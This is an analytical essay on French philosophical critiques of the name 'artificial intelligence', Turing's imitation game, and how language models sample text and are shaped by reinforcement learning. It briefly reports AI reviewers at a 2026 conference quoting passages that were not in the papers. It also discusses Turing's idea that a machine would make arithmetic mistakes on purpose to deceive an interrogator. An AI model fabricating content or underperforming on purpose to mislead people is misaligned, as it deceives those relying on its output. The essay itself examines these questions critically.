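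Alombert's *Pharmacologie de l’ « intelligence artificielle »* (2025) uses the example of Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI intends to be less "politically correct" than ChatGPT. The two produce different kinds of text. A user who thinks of Grok as a mind may wonder why it holds such opinions, while one who thinks of it as a product is more likely to ask what xAI's engineers did to get these results. Alombert says that companies build in their ideological biases during training. One of her words for this is *dressage*, which Simondon had used for what machines do instead of learning.

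Alombert writes of digital, computational or algorithmic automata instead of "artificial intelligence". She calls what language models do automated writing, and places it in a history that begins with the alphabet. Programmers had already automated some reading and writing with code, and companies can now use language models to produce text industrially. On this description, what happens to people who delegate their expression to such a system matters much more than whether the system thinks.

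"Digital automaton" is no better than "artificial intelligence" at revealing who owns the system. An automaton runs by itself, so the word may even discourage people from asking who runs it. Alombert herself leaves out the companies when she writes, in the same article, that digital automata short-circuit thinking and that algorithmic machines now direct the minds of millions of connected citizens, though she names the companies elsewhere.

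Alombert also replaces the industry's term "generative AI" with "extractive AI", which she borrows from a 2023 article by Cattan and Zolynski on the regulation of AI. This term describes more directly what companies do. They consume metals, water and electricity to build and run data centres, and they take text from Wikipedia, newspapers and digitized books without paying anyone to write more.

The comparison with mining is imperfect, because copying an article leaves the original in place, while mining removes the ore. Lemoine compares culture to soil that farmers have overworked, and Alombert agrees with him. New work may become scarce if writers cannot earn a living from it, or if automated text crowds it out. She and the economist Gaël Giraud have suggested that large AI companies pay into a common fund for new content and cooperative platforms. The word "extractive" helps explain why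 they should pay, but it is hardly a neutral replacement, since people who think that training on public text is legitimate will hear it as an accusation.

A name can also have effects whether or not it is accurate. Alban Leveau-Vallier asks about these effects in the first chapter of *Penser l'intelligence artificielle* (Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux, 2025), a collection to which Longo and Lassègue also contribute. In his title he asks what AI is the name of, and in his subtitle he refers to the "symbolic efficacy" of the signifier "artificial intelligence". A signifier is a word's sound or written form, apart from what it stands for. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss used "symbolic efficacy" to describe the real effects that symbols can have. His example was a shaman's song that helps a woman through a difficult birth.

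Such a song can help a patient who believes in its spirits, even though they do not exist. If "artificial intelligence" works on investors and customers in a similar way, a philosopher can show that the phrase is inaccurate without making it less effective. McCarthy was using it to raise money before he had a machine that fit the description. The collection's editors evidently found the familiar name useful too, since they put "artificial intelligence" in the title and "digital automation" in the subtitle.

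### Stupidity without a stupid machine

Alombert chose the title *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On Artificial Stupidity") to provoke people who present AI as the remedy for every problem, from loneliness to a shortage of teachers. The title is easy to misunderstand, and in her conversation with Verdier and Lemoine she explains that by "stupidity" she means a collective loss of meaning rather than an intellectual defect in an individual. She is referring to the weakening of people's mental capacities and, above all, to a flood of insipid text and images in which anything worth reading gets lost.

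Alombert retells a story from *The Atlantic* about a large machine-learning conference in 2026. The organizers received a huge number of papers, many written with AI, and had too few people to review them. They turned to AI systems for the reviews, and some researchers received comments quoting passages that weren't in their papers. Nobody has to be unintelligent for this to happen. Authors and organizers can each save time by generating papers and reviews, but together they damage the system scientists use to decide which papers to trust.

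Stiegler had used the expression mainly for the way artefacts can make people worse at thinking. Alombert keeps this meaning but pays more attention to the supply of texts that a whole society shares. Her version avoids the category mistake because it describes people and their institutions as becoming stupid. She does not think this is inevitable. In a passage that Lemoine reads out from the book, she blames near-monopolies' exclusive control of algorithms rather than the algorithms themselves. She may understate the part the algorithms play. The conference would have had the same trouble if the authors and organizers had used free software from a public university, because text had become easy to produce but still took a lot of work to check.

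### Should a chatbot say "I"?

Alombert's most specific proposal about language is that chatbots should not use the first person singular. When Verdier mentions the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who would require robots to talk like robots, Alombert agrees. A speaker uses "I" to refer to herself, so the word suggests reflection or consciousness. Even when a chatbot produces the sentence "I am not a human", the pronoun creates the impression that the rest of the sentence denies.

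In her view, companies exploit this impression to attach users to their products. She compares this practice to "dark patterns," interfaces designed to trick people, such as a bright button for accepting data collection beside a faint one for refusing it. The European Union's Digital Services Act prohibits dark patterns, and regulators could extend the prohibition to the chatbot's "I" if they counted it as a deceptive feature. She would also give users the right to choose how a chatbot addresses them.

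It is unclear how much the pronoun "I" affects the way people respond to chatbots. Alombert cites Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist. He was astonished that short exchanges with it could induce delusional thinking in normal people. But ELIZA worked largely by turning users' statements back into questions, so they may have responded more to the attention they seemed to be getting than to any "I". Ancient Greek potters inscribed cups with sentences like "I am the cup of so-and-so", and presumably nobody thought the cups were people. A chatbot that replied at once, remembered users' troubles and flattered them could encourage attachment without using the pronoun.

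Such a rule would also have to let a chatbot draft a letter in which "I" means the user. The wording that replaced "I" would matter too. If the software cannot open a file, the message might be "this assistant cannot open the file" or "OpenAI's software cannot open the file". Both avoid the first person, but only the second identifies the company behind the product, which Alombert's argument about concealment requires.

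The proposal also exposes a difficulty in her position. She calls the chatbot's "I" deceptive because it refers to nobody, which is a claim about the machine that may be true or false. But if asking whether a machine has a mind made no more sense than the question about the chair, the appearance of a mind could not be false. She could instead make the more modest claim that companies should not encourage users to believe in a mind without good evidence of one, and that might be enough for a regulator.

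### "Artificial intelligence does not exist"

The same difficulty appears when Alombert discusses speech. Lemoine asks why predicting the next word should be any different from forecasting a storm. Alombert answers that nobody can properly say these devices "speak". She says they carry out calculations and programs written by speaking beings, who could talk before such models existed, just as there were storms before meteorology, and who do not use the models to talk.

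Alombert denies that machines speak on the grounds that people and programs produce sentences by different processes, which is something researchers can investigate. She could instead have rejected the question itself, just as a parent can tell a child that the number seven is not green without meaning that it is some other colour. Her reason is incomplete, because a difference in origin and method is not enough to show that a machine cannot do the same thing. Birds flew before there was any science of aerodynamics and do not use its equations, yet an aeroplane designed with those equations also flies.

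Alombert can say that "intelligent" is too vague to tell us anything about a program and still claim that no program speaks, interprets or refers to itself. Her case then depends on these more specific claims and much less on the chair analogy. The claim about interpretation matters most, because she thinks interpretation is what allows people to produce something new.

Another apparent contradiction concerns whether AI exists. The Citéphilo notice opens by stating that "artificial intelligence does not exist", yet in her February 2025 essay Alombert wants to put it "at the service of collective intelligence". In the body of the essay she usually puts the term in quotation marks or adds *ladite* ("so-called"), but the heading above that passage has neither. In the later conversation she often just says "AI", and she warns against reducing it to conversational chatbots.

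Most of this is harmless. A legislator who believes that homeopathy has no effect can still write rules for homeopathic medicines, because everybody knows from the name which products she means. In Andler and Khamassi's terms, Alombert denies that machines have the property and makes proposals about the systems. But if Alombert can use the name without forgetting the firms, her readers can too, and she has to explain why the public cannot.

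Alombert holds both that all intelligence is artificial and that artificial intelligence does not exist. These claims are strange together, but they are consistent if intelligence is something people do with one another and with their techniques. On this reading, intelligence has always been artificial because it has always needed techniques, but artificial intelligence does not exist because no technique is intelligent by itself. This is probably the most charitable reading of her case, and it also explains the chair analogy and her hopes for "collective intelligence".

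Her examples of good technology fit this reading. She and her colleagues have worked on a tool that transcribes videos so that researchers can search for a word and jump to the moment when someone says it. She also praises Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare videos and an algorithm uses their judgements to recommend videos to others. In both cases the software calculates and people interpret, and calling the software intelligent would add nothing.

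Alombert describes a case that fits her account less well. A program can write an instruction for a second program, which writes a text that serves as an instruction for a third, and so on without end. Somebody has to start the process, and somebody may eventually read the result or suffer from it, but no person is thinking with these techniques in between. It therefore doesn't help much to say that intelligence lies in what people do with them. She calls this something like an automation of our symbolic environment itself, and admits that she has trouble finding the right description.

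## What did Turing propose, and do the critics read him correctly?

Alan Turing (1912–1954), an English mathematician who helped to found the theory of computation, is the usual authority for the view that machines can think. Yet Alombert, Longo and Lassègue all say that he is on their side and that his admirers have misread his best-known paper. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts from the question "Can machines think?", which Turing soon put aside. Answering it from the way people ordinarily use "machine" and "think" would amount to holding an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He offered no definition of his own, but replaced the question with one that he thought closely related and less ambiguous, stated in terms of a game.

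### The game and the forecasts

The imitation game has three players: a man, a woman and an interrogator of either sex, who sits in another room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator questions them to work out which is the man. They type their answers so that their voices don't reveal who they are. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about his hair, he might claim that it is shingled, with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman, but the man can write the same.

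Turing then asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part as when the game is played between a man and a woman. His question compares two error rates. Suppose a machine misleads the interrogator in thirty games out of a hundred. It falls short if men do so in forty, but does more than enough if men do so in only twenty.

At the end of the fifth section, Turing describes the game differently, without explaining why. He asks whether a suitably programmed computer can play the man's part satisfactorily when a man takes the woman's. He does not say whether this man should pose as a woman or just be himself while the interrogator works out which player is the machine. The rest of the paper fits the second reading better. Turing assumes that the machine's best strategy is to give the answers a man would naturally give, and in the English of 1950 "man"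 could mean any human being. Most people who now speak of the Turing test mean this contest between a human being and a machine.

Turing believed that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. Since guessing gives 50 per cent, a machine could meet this forecast even if interrogators could often tell it from the human player.

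In the 2026 conversation between Alombert and colleagues, Lemoine credits Turing with a much bolder bet, that within fifty years nobody would be able to distinguish a computer's answer to any question from a person's. Alombert does not challenge this, although she complains in her reply that people have attributed many claims to the paper that Turing does not make.

Turing sounded more cautious two years later in a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The Turing Digital Archive's *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* dates the broadcasts to 14 and 23 January 1952. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes Turing's estimate that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions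 barred. She calls it a myth that he expected a machine to pass his test by about 2000.

The two dates need not conflict, because the earlier one concerns five minutes of questions and an interrogator who is still usually right. But Turing had not put any subject off limits in 1950 either, so he may have become less confident.

### Did he predict machines that deceive?

In Alombert's reading of Turing's paper, the computer imitates a man who is himself passing for a woman. She says this makes the game a simulation of a simulation, though people often take it to be simply a machine imitating a human being. She concludes that Turing was announcing machines that could deceive, not machines that could think.

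She is right that the machine has to deceive. To the objection that an interrogator could identify the machine by its accuracy at arithmetic, Turing replies that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. He may have included such a mistake in his sample dialogue, where a player waits thirty seconds and then gives 105,621 as the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. Bodon (2023), in *L'interaction humain-machine à la lumière de Turing et Wittgenstein*, points out that the correct sum is 105,721 and that readers cannot tell whether a person made the mistake by accident or a machine made it deliberately. In the 1952 broadcast, as Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum, Turing said that the computer was "permitted all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man.

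The idea that the machine imitates an imitation has less support. A machine that takes over the man's part in the original game has to pass for a woman, but it need not imitate a man doing so, just as an actor who takes over the part of Hamlet need not imitate the previous actor. When Turing discusses strategy, he does not mention passing for a woman. Alombert's description comes from the opening of the paper and leaves out the later passage in which a man replaces the woman.

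A machine that has to deceive may also be doing more than deceiving. A spy who had to pass for a surgeon among surgeons for a year would need to know a good deal of surgery. Turing expected the game to be similarly demanding. He says people already play it, without the third player, in the *viva voce*, an oral examination to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

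He imagines such an examination on a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would not mind being compared to Christmas. The witness replies that "a winter's day" means a typical winter's day. An examiner who heard a student give these answers would normally conclude that she understood the line.

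Turing invented this dialogue in answer to Jefferson. In a 1949 lecture, Jefferson had refused to call a machine the equal of a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Signaling feelings artificially was not enough, and he called it "an easy contrivance". Alombert draws a similar contrast between speaking and simulating speech. Turing replied that someone who accepts only felt experience as proof of thought cannot be sure that other people think. In practice, we avoid the problem through "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He admitted that consciousness was somewhat mysterious, but did not think he had to solve that mystery before answering his question.

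Alombert could answer that we have other reasons to extend the convention to people, who have bodies and childhoods like our own. That is a serious reply to Turing, but it doesn't support her claim that he agreed with her.

Turing's plan for building the machine also makes the deception reading less likely. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people at that rate might need fifty years to finish the job. He thought it would be quicker to program something like a child's mind and then educate it with rewards, punishments and instructions in a symbolic language. He had already taught one such "child-machine" a few things, but considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Such a machine would acquire abilities it could use outside the game, whether or not anyone wanted to deceive an interrogator with them.

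### Would "think" need a new meaning?

Alombert also says that, for Turing, people would have to change what they usually mean by "think" to assert that a machine thinks. She is referring to the passage right after the forecast about the game. Turing calls the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he expects that by about 2000 "the use of words and general educated opinion" will have changed enough for people to talk of machines thinking without being contradicted.

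Turing therefore expected opinion to change as well as usage. When people stopped calling whales fish, they had learnt something about whales as well as changing how they used the word. Turing may have thought that people would learn something about machines in the same way. He doesn't say how much of the change would come from discovery and how much from a looser use of the word. Alombert mentions only the change in the word's use.

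She is right about the more limited point that Turing did not claim in 1950 that any existing machine thought in the ordinary sense. He also found the ordinary question too unclear to answer yes, which somewhat resembles her comparison with asking whether a chair is sitting. But she wants people to stop using such words for machines, while he expected them to continue and did not seem to mind.

According to Bodon, Turing held the more definite view that saying a machine thinks does no harm, provided nobody means that it reproduces human thought. Bodon relies on a sentence in which Turing asks whether machines may carry out something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a man does. In the 1950 paper, Turing raises this question as an objection to the game. A man who tried to pass for a machine would fail as soon as he had to do arithmetic, so a thinking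 machine might also fail to pass for a man. Turing calls the objection very strong and answers only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play well.

Bodon thus presents an objection as a doctrine. The passage still shows that Turing did not treat failure at the game as proof that a machine cannot think. He also thought the word "thinking" might already apply, without a new meaning, to something quite unlike what humans do.

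In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a radio talk given the following year, Turing (1951) defended the sort of expression that Canguilhem later objected to. He argued that it was "not altogether unreasonable to describe digital computers as brains", and that if any machine deserves the description, any digital computer does. This depends on a result he had explained in the 1950 paper, that a digital computer with enough storage and speed, and the right program, can reproduce the behaviour of any other machine that works in separate steps.

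In an introduction to Turing's 1950 paper, Jack Copeland quotes the logician Robin Gandy, a friend of Turing's, who described the paper as propaganda more than a deep contribution to philosophy. According to Gandy, Turing wanted philosophers and scientists to take seriously the idea that computers were "not merely calculating engines" but were capable of behaviour that people must count as intelligent. This is almost exactly the opposite of what Alombert finds in the paper, though a friend's account of Turing's intentions is not conclusive.

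A report that Turing wrote in 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory gives critics of the name more support. In its last section, headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on its properties. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or see little plan in it, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence".

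Turing illustrated this with chess. One person plays against two opponents, a human and a "paper machine", which is a person following written rules as a computer would. Turing had tried a version of this experiment himself, and said the player may find it quite difficult to tell which opponent is which.

Turing's words "temptation" and "imagine" suggest an illusion, like the one Simondon described when he said that a robot needs a spectator. The remark could also explain the effect of calling ChatGPT an automaton that calculates. Critics who do so offer an explanation of its behaviour, and people who accept it feel less inclined to see a mind. But if Turing is right, a good explanation of a human being's behaviour should also make people less inclined to see a mind in that human being.

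Proudfoot compares Turing's view of intelligence with a common philosophical view of colour, on which being red partly consists in looking red to normal observers under normal conditions. The observers are not making a mistake, because their response is part of what the concept means, so she does not think Turing was describing an illusion. On her reading, a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in a real game with no restriction on the questions. She treats this as a sufficient condition and not as a definition, since an intelligent machine could fail. Turing declined to define thinking in the 1952 broadcast, and said that if he had to, he could probably only call it a sort of buzzing inside his head.

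Her interpretation explains why Turing tested an interrogator instead of giving the machine a series of problems to solve. One difficulty is that the interrogator has to decide which player is the machine, not whether the machine seems intelligent. An interrogator who found the machine's answers brilliant might identify it for that reason.

If Proudfoot is right, Alombert cannot simply contrast real thinking with the appearance of thinking, because under suitable conditions the appearance would be enough. Alombert would have to argue that intelligence is unlike colour. There is a good case for this, since a candidate who impresses every examiner for an hour may turn out to have memorized the answers. Turing and Newman considered a similar machine in the broadcast, one that searches a vast store of ready-made conversations. According to Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum, they answered that the search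 might take "thousands of millions of years". That removes the practical worry, but it also suggests that how a machine arrives at its answers matters.

### Discrete machines and continuous systems

Longo and Lassègue concentrate on a passage about physics. In *Laplace, Turing et la géométrie impossible du "jeu de l'imitation"*, Longo leaves aside the man and the woman in the imitation game and asks whether a digital machine could be the functional equivalent of a brain. In *Actualité de Turing*, Longo and Lassègue (2020) connect his answer with the rest of Turing's career. Both texts start from Turing's definition of a discrete-state machine as one that jumps from one definite state to another.

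Turing's example is a wheel that turns through a third of a circle every second unless someone stops it with a lever. It lights a lamp in one of its three positions. A small table gives the next position for each combination of current position and lever setting, so anyone who knows the starting position and the lever's movements can work out where the wheel will be at any later time. A digital computer is the same type of machine with many more states. The one then working at Manchester had about 2^165,000 states.

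This reminded Turing of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's view that someone who knew the position and velocity of every particle could predict the whole future of the universe. Turing thought such prediction was more practicable for his machines than for the universe, where moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre could decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. This does not happen in a discrete-state machine, and reasonably accurate knowledge of its present state gives reasonably accurate knowledge of its later ones. Longo and Lassègue would like to call the "butterfly effect" the "electron effect", because Turing published his example about a decade before the meteorologist Edward Lorenz demonstrated the phenomenon, which became better known only from 1972.

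Longo illustrates the difference with the logistic equation, in which each value of x determines the next:

x(n+1) = k · x(n) · (1 − x(n))

When k is 4, a tiny change in the starting value can lead to a completely different sequence. The following table shows how rounding affects a calculation that starts at 0.3. The calculation in the middle column keeps about ten decimal places, although the table prints only three. In the right-hand column, the calculator rounds each result to three places before using it in the next step.

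| Step | Ten places kept | Rounded at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.341 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.363 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.278 |
| 11 | 0.166 | 0.803 |

The difference begins at step 2, where the calculator rounds 0.5376 to 0.538. Nine steps later, one value is near 0 and the other is near 1, although both calculations use the same equation.

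Both columns are repeatable, however, because a computer that starts again from 0.3 and rounds in the same way will print the same numbers. Nobody can start a physical system at exactly 0.3, because no measurement is exact. An experimenter who measures to three places knows only that the system began between 0.2995 and 0.3005. If the system followed the same equation, two runs that began in that range could look unrelated after a dozen steps.

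Longo uses this to identify the machine. The interrogator asks both players to start again from the same initial conditions and compares each player's two runs. A computer simulating a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, will trace the same path twice, while a real double pendulum will soon depart from its first path.

This is a good way to tell a computer from a pendulum, but it would be hard to apply to a person. An interrogator cannot return a human player to the state he was in five minutes ago. If she repeats a question, he will remember it. A chatbot that receives the earlier conversation as input can also refer back to it. Programmers can also make a machine vary its answers. Turing had already described computers with a random element, which act on the result of something like the throw of a die.

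Longo anticipates this defence. He says a random element would make every run different, and in some cases the runs would be equally realistic. But in his view the programmer is then only imitating the pendulum's behaviour and no longer simulating its laws.

Turing wrote that machines surprised him very often, so the comparison with Laplace does not mean that people can foresee what a computer will do. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that returned a number for any sixteen-figure number it was given, and he defied anyone to work out from these results the output for a number they had not tried. He also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often have little idea what was going on inside it.

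Turing came close to Stiegler's idea of dis-automatisation. He wrote that intelligent behaviour presumably involves a slight departure from the "completely disciplined behaviour involved in computation". Unlike Stiegler, he believed that machines could manage this by learning. Their basic rules of operation would stay the same, but they could change other rules that were only temporarily valid. He compared this to the United States Constitution, which remains in force while legislators change ordinary laws.

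### Imitation and modelling

Turing knew that the brain might not resemble his machines. "The nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine," he wrote, since a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a nerve cell may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. Longo and Lassègue quote this passage, stopping just before Turing's reply, to show that his paper combines two contradictory theses, that a discrete model like a computer can describe the mind and that it cannot.

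He asks the reader to consider a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which people then used for certain calculations. Turing says that a digital computer could not predict exactly what answer the analyser would give to a problem, but could give the right sort of answer. If the interrogator asked for the value of π, the computer might choose at random from five numbers:

| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
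|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The interrogator would then find it very difficult to tell the computer from the analyser. Turing makes only the same claim about the brain. He grants that it is continuous but denies that an interrogator who sees only typed answers could take advantage of this. One can consistently hold that the brain is not a discrete machine and that a discrete machine could answer questions as a person does.

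His reply assumes that a program can find the right sort of answer for a person as it can for an analyser. Working out what a particular woman might plausibly write about her childhood is much harder than listing plausible values of π, and Turing had no evidence in 1950 that anyone could write a program to do it. But the program would not have to follow the exact course of one person's brain, just as a weather program can produce a realistic winter without predicting next winter's storms. Longo also sees value in simulation. He says that it has greatly reduced the cost of aircraft by making wind tunnels almost unnecessary, and that nothing shows the geometry of a chaotic system better than a powerful computer.

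He is mainly concerned with what we can justifiably conclude about a system from a program that successfully resembles it. By modeling a system, he means writing down the laws that are supposed to govern it. An imitation only has to be indistinguishable from the system when someone observes both through the same interface, such as a keyboard and screen. For example, a toy that plays recorded birdsong can fool a birdwatcher without showing how a bird's throat works, while a mechanical model of the throat might sound terrible and still explain how the bird sings.

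Longo and Lassègue take their example of modelling from Turing's 1952 paper on morphogenesis, the process by which organisms acquire their form. Turing wrote equations for chemicals that react with one another and spread through tissue. At first the mixture looks uniform, but its equilibrium is unstable. A fluctuation too small to observe can upset it, and the reaction and diffusion then produce a pattern. Turing's account describes a natural process and could prove false. Longo and Lassègue contrast it with the imitation game, in which the programmer aims only to deceive an interrogator.

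Longo and Lassègue are right that Turing was doing different things in the two papers. In 1950 he never offered success at the game as evidence about how the brain works, and he wanted typewritten answers to hide physical differences he considered irrelevant. His extreme example of such a difference, in the 1952 broadcast, was the brain's "consistency of cold porridge". So anyone who treats a conversational program as a theory of the brain cannot appeal to him. But a program could fail as a model of the brain and still be intelligent in some other way, a possibility Turing took seriously. Longo and Lassègue's distinction does not rule this out, and neither does Simondon's point, which Alombert repeats, that equal results do not show that the operations are equal.

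Longo and Lassègue also argue that the game undermines itself, because the reader has to identify with an interrogator who can no longer tell the players apart, yet must tell them apart to imagine the game at all. They conclude that the reader's position is contradictory, and compare this with Turing's 1936 proof that some things are beyond calculation. The argument is not convincing, because people can understand someone else's mistake without making it themselves. For example, an audience can follow a comedy in which a man fails to recognize his own wife in disguise, and know who she is throughout.

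The critics connect Turing's choice of a man and a woman for the game with his homosexuality, which he had to conceal in Britain in 1950 and about which the police questioned him in 1952. They see the game as partly camouflage. This might explain why he thought of the example, but it doesn't determine what his arguments establish.

### What would a pass show?

Judges in actual contests have sometimes relied on clues that have little to do with understanding. In *From human intelligence to artificial smartness*, Kabbach (2024) quotes two reports by Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who studied such contests. In one conversation, the judge correctly identified the human player, who had made a lot of spelling mistakes. Warwick and Shah advise human players not to show that they know a lot, in case the judge decides they are too clever to be human.

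Programmers can take advantage of this. "Eugene Goostman", the winner of one contest, posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave it an excuse for not knowing things. The media reported that the program had passed Turing's test. Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum, denies that it did, though she accepts that Turing's rules allow such a trick. A false identity would probably help less in an hour's conversation than in five minutes, because the interrogator would have time to ask about it.

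Kabbach identifies intelligence in Turing's sense with ordinary human behaviour, including its mistakes. Companies instead want what Kabbach calls smartness, behaviour that meets an ideal such as perfect spelling. In early 2024 Kabbach therefore argued that ChatGPT would not pass Turing's test. But Turing cannot have meant that only human behaviour is intelligent, since he allowed that a machine might think and still fail the imitation game. Kabbach's argument about ChatGPT also concerns a product designed to be correct, but an experimenter can tell a language model to spell badly and pretend not to know things, and Turing had recommended deliberate mistakes from the start.

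What a result shows depends greatly on how long the conversation lasts and what counts as success. If a program only just met Turing's 1950 forecast, interrogators would still identify it correctly in up to 70 per cent of short conversations, and a few tricks might explain their mistakes in the others. A program would be much more impressive if hundreds of interrogators talked to it for hours, on any subject they liked, and picked it as the human as often as they picked the real one.

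In that case, the answer to Turing's replacement question would be yes, and he would expect educated people to start saying that the program thinks. On Proudfoot's reading, they would be right, because a machine that appears intelligent under these conditions is intelligent. Alombert would say that engineers had built a deceptive machine. Longo and Lassègue would accept that nobody could tell the players apart through a keyboard and screen, but would deny that the program was a model of the brain.

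None of them would have to give up their position, since a machine could deceive people, work differently from a brain and still be intelligent. But critics who say the program is not intelligent could no longer point to something it was unable to say as evidence, and would have to rely on what they know about how it produces its answers.

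## Is it accurate to say that language models only calculate probable text?

Alombert and Longo both think that the way language models produce answers prevents those answers from being truly new. In her February 2025 essay, Alombert writes that ChatGPT calculates the most probable sequence of signs for a request, much as a phone completes a message. She says it generates the most likely expressions from averages of past ones, and so systematically eliminates unusual expressions, which are too rare in the data to count. Because she thinks cultures change through departures from the norm, she concludes that these programs threaten the renewal of culture.

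Longo, in *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, makes a similar argument with more mathematics. He defines a large language model as a probability distribution over sequences of characters, in which "pizza" is more likely than "wood" after "Marie's favourite dish is". In his view, choosing words by such mathematical criteria imposes averages, a sort of mechanized common sense, whereas people invent by taking risks, as a jazz singer does when she changes a few notes of a standard in front of an audience.

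Someone could accept that these programs calculate without accepting the rest, so it helps to follow the calculation.

### From scores to words

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If only three words could continue "Time is a" and their scores were 2, 1 and 0, the powers would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the first word would have a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67.

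| Next word | Score | Probability | After a top-p cut at 0.9 | At temperature 2, no cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| thief | 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| weaver | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.19 |

The simplest way to choose the next word is to take the most likely one every time. Longo points out that the same question would then always get the same answer, so companies added randomness. The program picks a word at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

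Engineers can adjust the draw. With top-p sampling, the program keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, and discards the rest. "River" and "thief" together reach 0.91, so a threshold of 0.9 removes "weaver". Engineers can also set the temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax. A temperature of 2 turns the scores into 1, 0.5 and 0, which makes the probabilities more equal. "River" and "thief" then add up to only about 0.81, so a threshold of 0.9 would keep "weaver".

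The example partly supports Alombert. The cut removed "weaver" because it was improbable, regardless of whether it was a good metaphor. But the program doesn't always choose the most probable word. Even without raising the temperature, it would write something other than "river" one time in three. If it made ten choices with these odds, it would have less than a 2 per cent chance of choosing the most probable word every time.

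Ordinary sampling does not look for the most probable sequence. Suppose the most probable next word has a probability of 0.6, but no word that could follow it has a probability above 0.3. Another word has a probability of 0.4 and a continuation with a probability of 0.9. Any pair that starts with the first word has a probability of at most 0.18, while the pair that starts with the other word has a probability of 0.36. A program would have to compare whole sequences to find the more probable pair.

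In her 2026 conversation with colleagues, Alombert says she can predict that 99 people in 100 will get up and go to work, but not that one particular man, after a nightmare, will stay at home and perhaps change his life. A forecaster making a single guess about each person would say "goes to work" every time and miss all the exceptions. A program that wrote stories by drawing from the same probabilities would have the man stay at home in about one story in a hundred, though this would not help anyone find the real man.

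Longo says companies introduced chance to make people believe the machine is creative. He notes that the random numbers could come from heat fluctuations in the computer, or from whether the number of requests at some point in the network is odd or even. He is right that randomness has little to do with invention, because a novelist who picked words by rolling dice would surprise her readers without having any ideas.

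### Averages and context

The word "average" is also misleading because a model's probabilities depend on all the text it has received, not only on how common an expression is in general. If Marie is a termite in the story so far, a good model will make "wood" more likely than "pizza" as her favourite dish, which a program that averaged everything people have written about favourite dishes could not do. A phrase that hardly anyone has written can therefore be the most likely continuation of an unusual text.

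A language model can also produce sentences that are not in its training data. It learns numerical parameters from those texts and uses them to calculate probabilities for new combinations of words. Longo's definition refers to "existing" sequences, which suggests that the program only retrieves stored text, but he later accepts that some of its word sequences have never occurred before. He compares them to clouds in which people recognize an elephant or the profile of an aunt. The shapes are new and unpredictable, but in his view their meaning comes from the people who look at them.

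Training has also changed what "probable" means. In the basic form of training, engineers adjust the parameters so that the model gives high probabilities to the words that come next in a huge collection of texts. Companies often then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training software makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The scoring program may check whether an answer is correct or whether code passes its tests.

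In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, but the right answer is five. Suppose that 70 out of 100 texts about the puzzle give the wrong answer. A model that reproduced those proportions would be wrong 70 per cent of the time. If engineers then rewarded the model only for answering "five cents", the probability of that answer might rise from 30 to 99 per cent without any new texts. The most probable answer would then be the one rewarded in training, even though most of the texts get the puzzle wrong.

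A model trained with rewards for right answers still works by calculation, and so does the software that changes its parameters. The earlier training still matters, because the model has to produce a right answer occasionally before anyone can reward it. But engineers are no longer trying to get "the average of past expressions".

Reinforcement learning can also make answers more alike. If the people who score poems slightly prefer one style, training may lead the model to write almost every poem in that style. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers to open-ended requests with the scores of reward models, programs that stand in for human raters during training. The scores matched human ratings less well when people thought the answers were about equally good, or disagreed about them. A reward model may therefore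 favour one answer where people would have been happy with several.

This explanation of uniformity would suit Alombert's wider argument better than her own does, because companies decide which answers to reward, whereas averages sound like something nobody chose.

### Many rivers

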